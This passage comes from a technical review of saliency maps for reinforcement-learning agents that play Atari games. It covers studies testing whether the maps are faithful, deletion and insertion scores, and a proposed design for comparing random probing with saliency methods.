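In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation is that the agent used the score to tell where it was on a familiar route. The researchers tested this by resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it or making it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's salience over time stayed close to the original pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience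 were only 0.04 to 0.27.

The last hypothesis, which the researchers formed while watching the maps, was that enemies became more salient as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support it. Of five enemies, one was somewhat more salient when closer and another somewhat less. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlations between distance and salience were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

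Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent, but not for explaining its behaviour. Their results are better evidence against the interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. A network need not treat the left and right sides of the screen alike, so a map that changes when the tunnel moves may describe the network accurately. The map of Amidar correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but could not show how. The supposed link between salience and distance hardly appeared in the maps.

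Random probing would probably do no better on these tests. Additive noise also changes pixels without changing the state of the game. An accurate average would show the same asymmetry around the tunnel, and people could misread it just as easily. Mapping many game states would help a little by revealing sooner that the agent's response to tunnels depends on where they are.

### Following saliency through training

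In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticism by measuring saliency more systematically and pairing it with behavioural tests. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames, and repeat this throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in an object's share must come from the network's weights, and the earlier versions of each agent in effect serve as controls.

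They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon gave less weight to the bricks and more to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose back to about 60% of the total weight in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action. It stayed at about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities directly.

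The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward during much of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the surrounding wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. The lost reward shows that the bricks affected what the DQN and QR-DQN agents did. Saliency alone could not have shown this, because DQN outputs values, and the bricks could have been salient only as a guide to how much reward was left.

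A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps still gave that ball some weight, and when the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

These results are encouraging for saliency, but they validate the total saliency of whole objects, not the details of any map. In Breakout, they also consist of a single comparison between two pairs of algorithms. Beylier and colleagues had to choose in advance which objects to measure, so they could have missed a feature they had not listed.

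Beylier and colleagues mainly used a propagation method, but they got the same overall pattern with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation. The SmoothGrad result suggests that random probing could produce similar profiles for agents whose weights are unavailable.

### Scores for faithfulness

The deletion score is the most direct way to measure a map's faithfulness with a single number. The experimenter removes parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score indicates a more faithful map.

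For example, suppose a frame has ten patches and only one matters. Removing that patch lowers the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.3. A map that ranks it first gets an average of 0.3 over the ten steps. A map that ranks it fifth gets four steps at 0.9 and six at 0.3, for an average of 0.54. The insertion score starts with everything hidden and uncovers the highest-ranked parts first, so higher is better.

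Both scores depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing pixels. Huber and colleagues calculated insertion scores for their Atari agents with black pixels and again with random ones. These are the results for Pac-Man, using a measure of how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives:

| Map | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
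| Hiding one square at a time | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Blurring | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA scored best in the test with black pixels, but worse than a random map in the test with random pixels. When SARFA blurred regions instead of blacking them out, its random-pixel score rose to 1.12 and its black-pixel score fell to about that of a random map. Across most of the games, maps made by blacking out regions did best with black pixels, while maps made by blurring or by hiding squares in grey did best with random pixels. The scores therefore depend partly on how the change used to make a map combines with the change used to test it. Both tests also alter the frame drastically, so an action-triggered average made with weak noise might score badly on them even if it described the effect of small changes perfectly.

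Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a related problem with medical images. They compared methods for explaining a network that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. When they replaced patches with an extremely dark value, the best method's deletion score was almost the same as that of a random ordering (0.346 and 0.355). When they made the network skip the patches, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512.

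The likely reason is that the dark patches were unlike anything in the training data, so the network lost confidence whichever parts of the image they covered. Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods also changed. That finding is less certain for the two best methods, because their confidence intervals overlapped under every type of replacement. The network was also right on only 57% of test scans, though a faithful map should describe a mediocre network as accurately as a good one. This network can skip patches because it is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches. The convolutional networks common in game agents cannot skip patches this way.

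Another approach is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and retrain the network. The new network is trained on the altered images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Sara Hooker and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that several saliency methods did little better than random rankings.

Retraining has its own flaws. If the experimenter removes the ball from a game and retrains, the new agent may learn to follow the ball's shadow and play just as well. The score would then make the ball seem unimportant to the original agent, even though that agent might have ignored the shadow completely. If the experimenter removes the ball by covering it with a grey square in every frame, the new agent can follow the square. Each test also requires training a new agent from scratch, which takes far longer than making the map.

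### A fair comparison

The simulator provides a better standard because it can switch off a lamp or move a ball and redraw the whole frame, which lets the experimenter measure how much each object affects the agent's choice. The following design uses these measurements to compare random probing with saliency maps. As in earlier designs, the numbers are rules of thumb.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
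| Agents with a planted cue | 20, trained in a game where a lamp shows which side the ball will land on |
| Control agents | 19 trained with a lamp that lights at random, and 19 untrained networks |
| Standard | The change in left's lead over right when the simulator switches the lamp, moves the ball or removes its shadow |
| States | The same 200 base observations for every method, chosen before anyone makes a map |
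| Response | Left's lead over right for every method, except that SARFA keeps its own formula |
| Budgets | 250, 2,500 and 50,000 queries per state, with one gradient counted as three queries |
| Tuning | The same number of trial settings for every method, on separate agents |

An agent may ignore the planted lamp if it can do well enough by watching the ball. The experimenter therefore first has to switch the lamp in each base observation and record how far the lead moves. Agents that ignore the lamp belong with the controls.

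Scores should compare an object's share of the map across agents, because a large paddle may collect more of the total weight than a small lamp just by covering more pixels. The lamp is the same size in every game, so if its share is higher for a lamp-using agent than for all 19 agents trained with a random lamp, the method has detected the cue. This test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Comparing the same agent with the 19 untrained networks is the salmon test. To measure false marks, the experimenter finds states in which removing the shadow has no effect and checks whether the map gives the shadow more weight than an empty area of the same size.

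The query budget will affect the outcome. Blurring 256 positions takes 257 queries, including one for the original frame. If the lead is a linear function of the 1,764 patches used earlier, an action-triggered average has a cosine similarity with the true pattern of only 0.35 after 250 probes and 0.98 after 50,000. So blurring will probably do better with a small budget, and a comparison at the large budget will test whether extra probes make up the difference.

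Most methods may pass a test with a single lamp in a fixed position, so the experiment would be more informative with cues that exploit known weaknesses. Methods that hide one region at a time should fail when two lamps always give the same signal. Averaging should fail when a lamp signals "left" by being either very bright or very dark, at least around a frame where its brightness is normal. A lamp that moves with the paddle would test whether maps from different states can be combined.

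Perhaps nobody has run the whole comparison, but several studies include parts of it. Greydanus and colleagues planted cues in Atari games by adding pixels at the top of the screen that showed what an expert agent would do. They trained agents to predict the expert's choices with these cues visible, and report that saliency maps helped non-experts recognize agents that were succeeding for the wrong reasons. But they tested how people used one method and did not compare it with random probing. Huber and colleagues came closest to equal conditions. They compared five methods on the same states, tuned the settings systematically and allowed each method about three seconds per map. However, they did not plant a cue, judge the maps against interventions on game objects or include a method that averages over additive noise. Maier and colleagues built an emulator that could supply exact answers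 about the game machine, but they have not yet used it to rank methods or study a trained agent.

### What a faithful map leaves out

Even if a method passes all these tests, its map would show which inputs matter but not how the policy uses them. A lamp might indicate which way to go, or only that the ball is in play. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend testing what each possible role predicts. If the lamp indicates a direction, switching it should change the balance between left and right. If it indicates that the ball is in play, switching it should mainly change the balance between moving and staying still.

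The computation itself is harder to discover. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip whose design is completely known. They examined its wiring, damaged parts of it, measured how its components responded and searched for simple patterns in its overall activity. According to Maier and colleagues, the methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organized, even with perfect and unlimited data. The Atari 2600 games that agents are trained to play run on a close relative of this chip.

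The comparison has limits because engineers designed the chip, whereas training shaped the network. But the difficulty remains even with access to a network's internal activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned to report two features of its input reliably, a simple sum and a complicated combination. In the last layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the complicated one for about 5%. A researcher who judged importance by variation would conclude that the network hardly used the complicated feature, although it reported both equally well.

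One reply is that a map can be useful without explaining the computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as models, which are useful if they help people predict and control a system. Atrey and colleagues likewise accept maps as a source of hypotheses. On this view, a map of the game agent is useful if it narrows 441 patches of screen to a lamp, a ball and a paddle, because the experimenter can then test all three in the simulator within minutes.

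This reply makes omissions more serious than false marks, because an experimenter may never think of switching off a lamp that the map leaves out, whereas wrongly marking the shadow wastes only one test. For choosing the next experiment, it is therefore better to combine maps from methods that miss different things, such as additive noise and random masks, and to test everything that either of them marks.
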